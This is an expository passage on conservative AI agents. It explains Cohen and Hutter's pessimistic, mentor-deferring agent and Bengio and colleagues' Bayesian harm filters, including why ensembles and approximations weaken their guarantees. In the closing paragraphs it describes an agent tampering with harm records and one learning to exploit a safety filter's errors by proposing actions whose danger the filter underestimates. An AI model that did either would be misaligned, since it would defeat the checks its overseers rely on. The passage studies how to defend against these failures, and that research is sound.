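### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent itself instead of adding a separate filter. Their agent has a posterior over models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share $c$ of the posterior, say 95%, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. This agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. It does this when the mentor's way of acting might earn much more reward than its own plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

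They prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-c}{k_E\,p(\text{true model})},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

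The proof uses a hypothetical model that matches the true model until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $k_E$ is the hypothetical model's prior probability divided by the true model's.

1. Until $E$ happens, both models predict exactly the same data, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights at $k_E$.
2. The true model's weight probably never falls far, by the same kind of argument as for the harm filter, so the twin's weight doesn't either.
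3. If $c$ is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers.
4. Under the twin, a plan that causes $E$ immediately is worth nothing. The agent therefore picks another plan or asks the mentor.

If the true model has prior probability 0.01 and $k_E$ is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires the agent to consider 99.995% of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make the decisions for a long period before the agent takes over could raise the true model's starting weight. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that are harmless or good, because the argument applies to them as much as to disasters.

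Bengio and colleagues use similar reasoning about faulty records. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. No data can distinguish them until the recording fails. A filter with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm.

### What an ensemble leaves out

These guarantees fail if a deep ensemble replaces the posterior, because nothing then keeps the true theory's weight above a minimum, and that weight is zero if no member has learned the theory. Taking the worst case over the members gives a bound only if at least one member is as pessimistic as the truth, which training doesn't ensure. The twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof fits the data exactly as well as the true model, so Bayes' rule preserves its weight relative to the true model's. Gradient descent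 need not preserve the twin, and the members may all learn the version without the disaster.

Even exact posterior sampling can require many samples to include an unlikely theory. Five exact samples would have a 5% chance of including theory C from the table, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300. A theory with weight 0.00005 would need about 60,000 samples for the same 95% chance.

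Dropout with a fixed rate fails at the same step, because the data don't change the probabilities of its masks. The worst case over masks also depends on how many masks the software draws. With ten units and a rate of one half, 20 passes will almost never include the mask that removes every unit, while 10,000 passes almost certainly will.

An approximation can be close to the posterior by the usual measures and still lose the warning. If a variational method dropped theory C, the KL divergence of its approximation from the posterior would be only 0.01 nats, but the bound on harm would fall from 0.6 to 0.02. An approximation that works well for prediction can therefore be poor for bounding harm, which requires accuracy about theories that contribute little to the average.

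### Proposed approximations

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have a practical filter. They mainly propose amortised inference, in which a network learns in advance to estimate posterior probabilities or sample theories, so that little computation remains when the agent acts. Prior-data fitted networks apply the same idea to predictions, but output the average over theories, which was 0.0087 in the example. The filter needs the theories themselves, and Bengio and colleagues consider finding the right set much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest that Markov chain Monte Carlo could help the network.

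To find a cautious theory quickly, they propose sampling at a low temperature. Sampling in proportion to the products in the table would pick C 69% of the time. A temperature of 0.25, which raises each product to the fourth power, would increase that to 99%. Cooling here is a search method, not a sign that the model is wrong, as a cold posterior often is.

Complete theories of the world would be too large for such calculations, so they would also like bounds that need only partial explanations, such as the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They mention that learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit excessive caution. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as intractable except with very simple models, but hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour in practice.

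None of this accounts for the network's own errors. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to correct for them conservatively and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. Learning to do so would be another case of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits errors in the safety filter.
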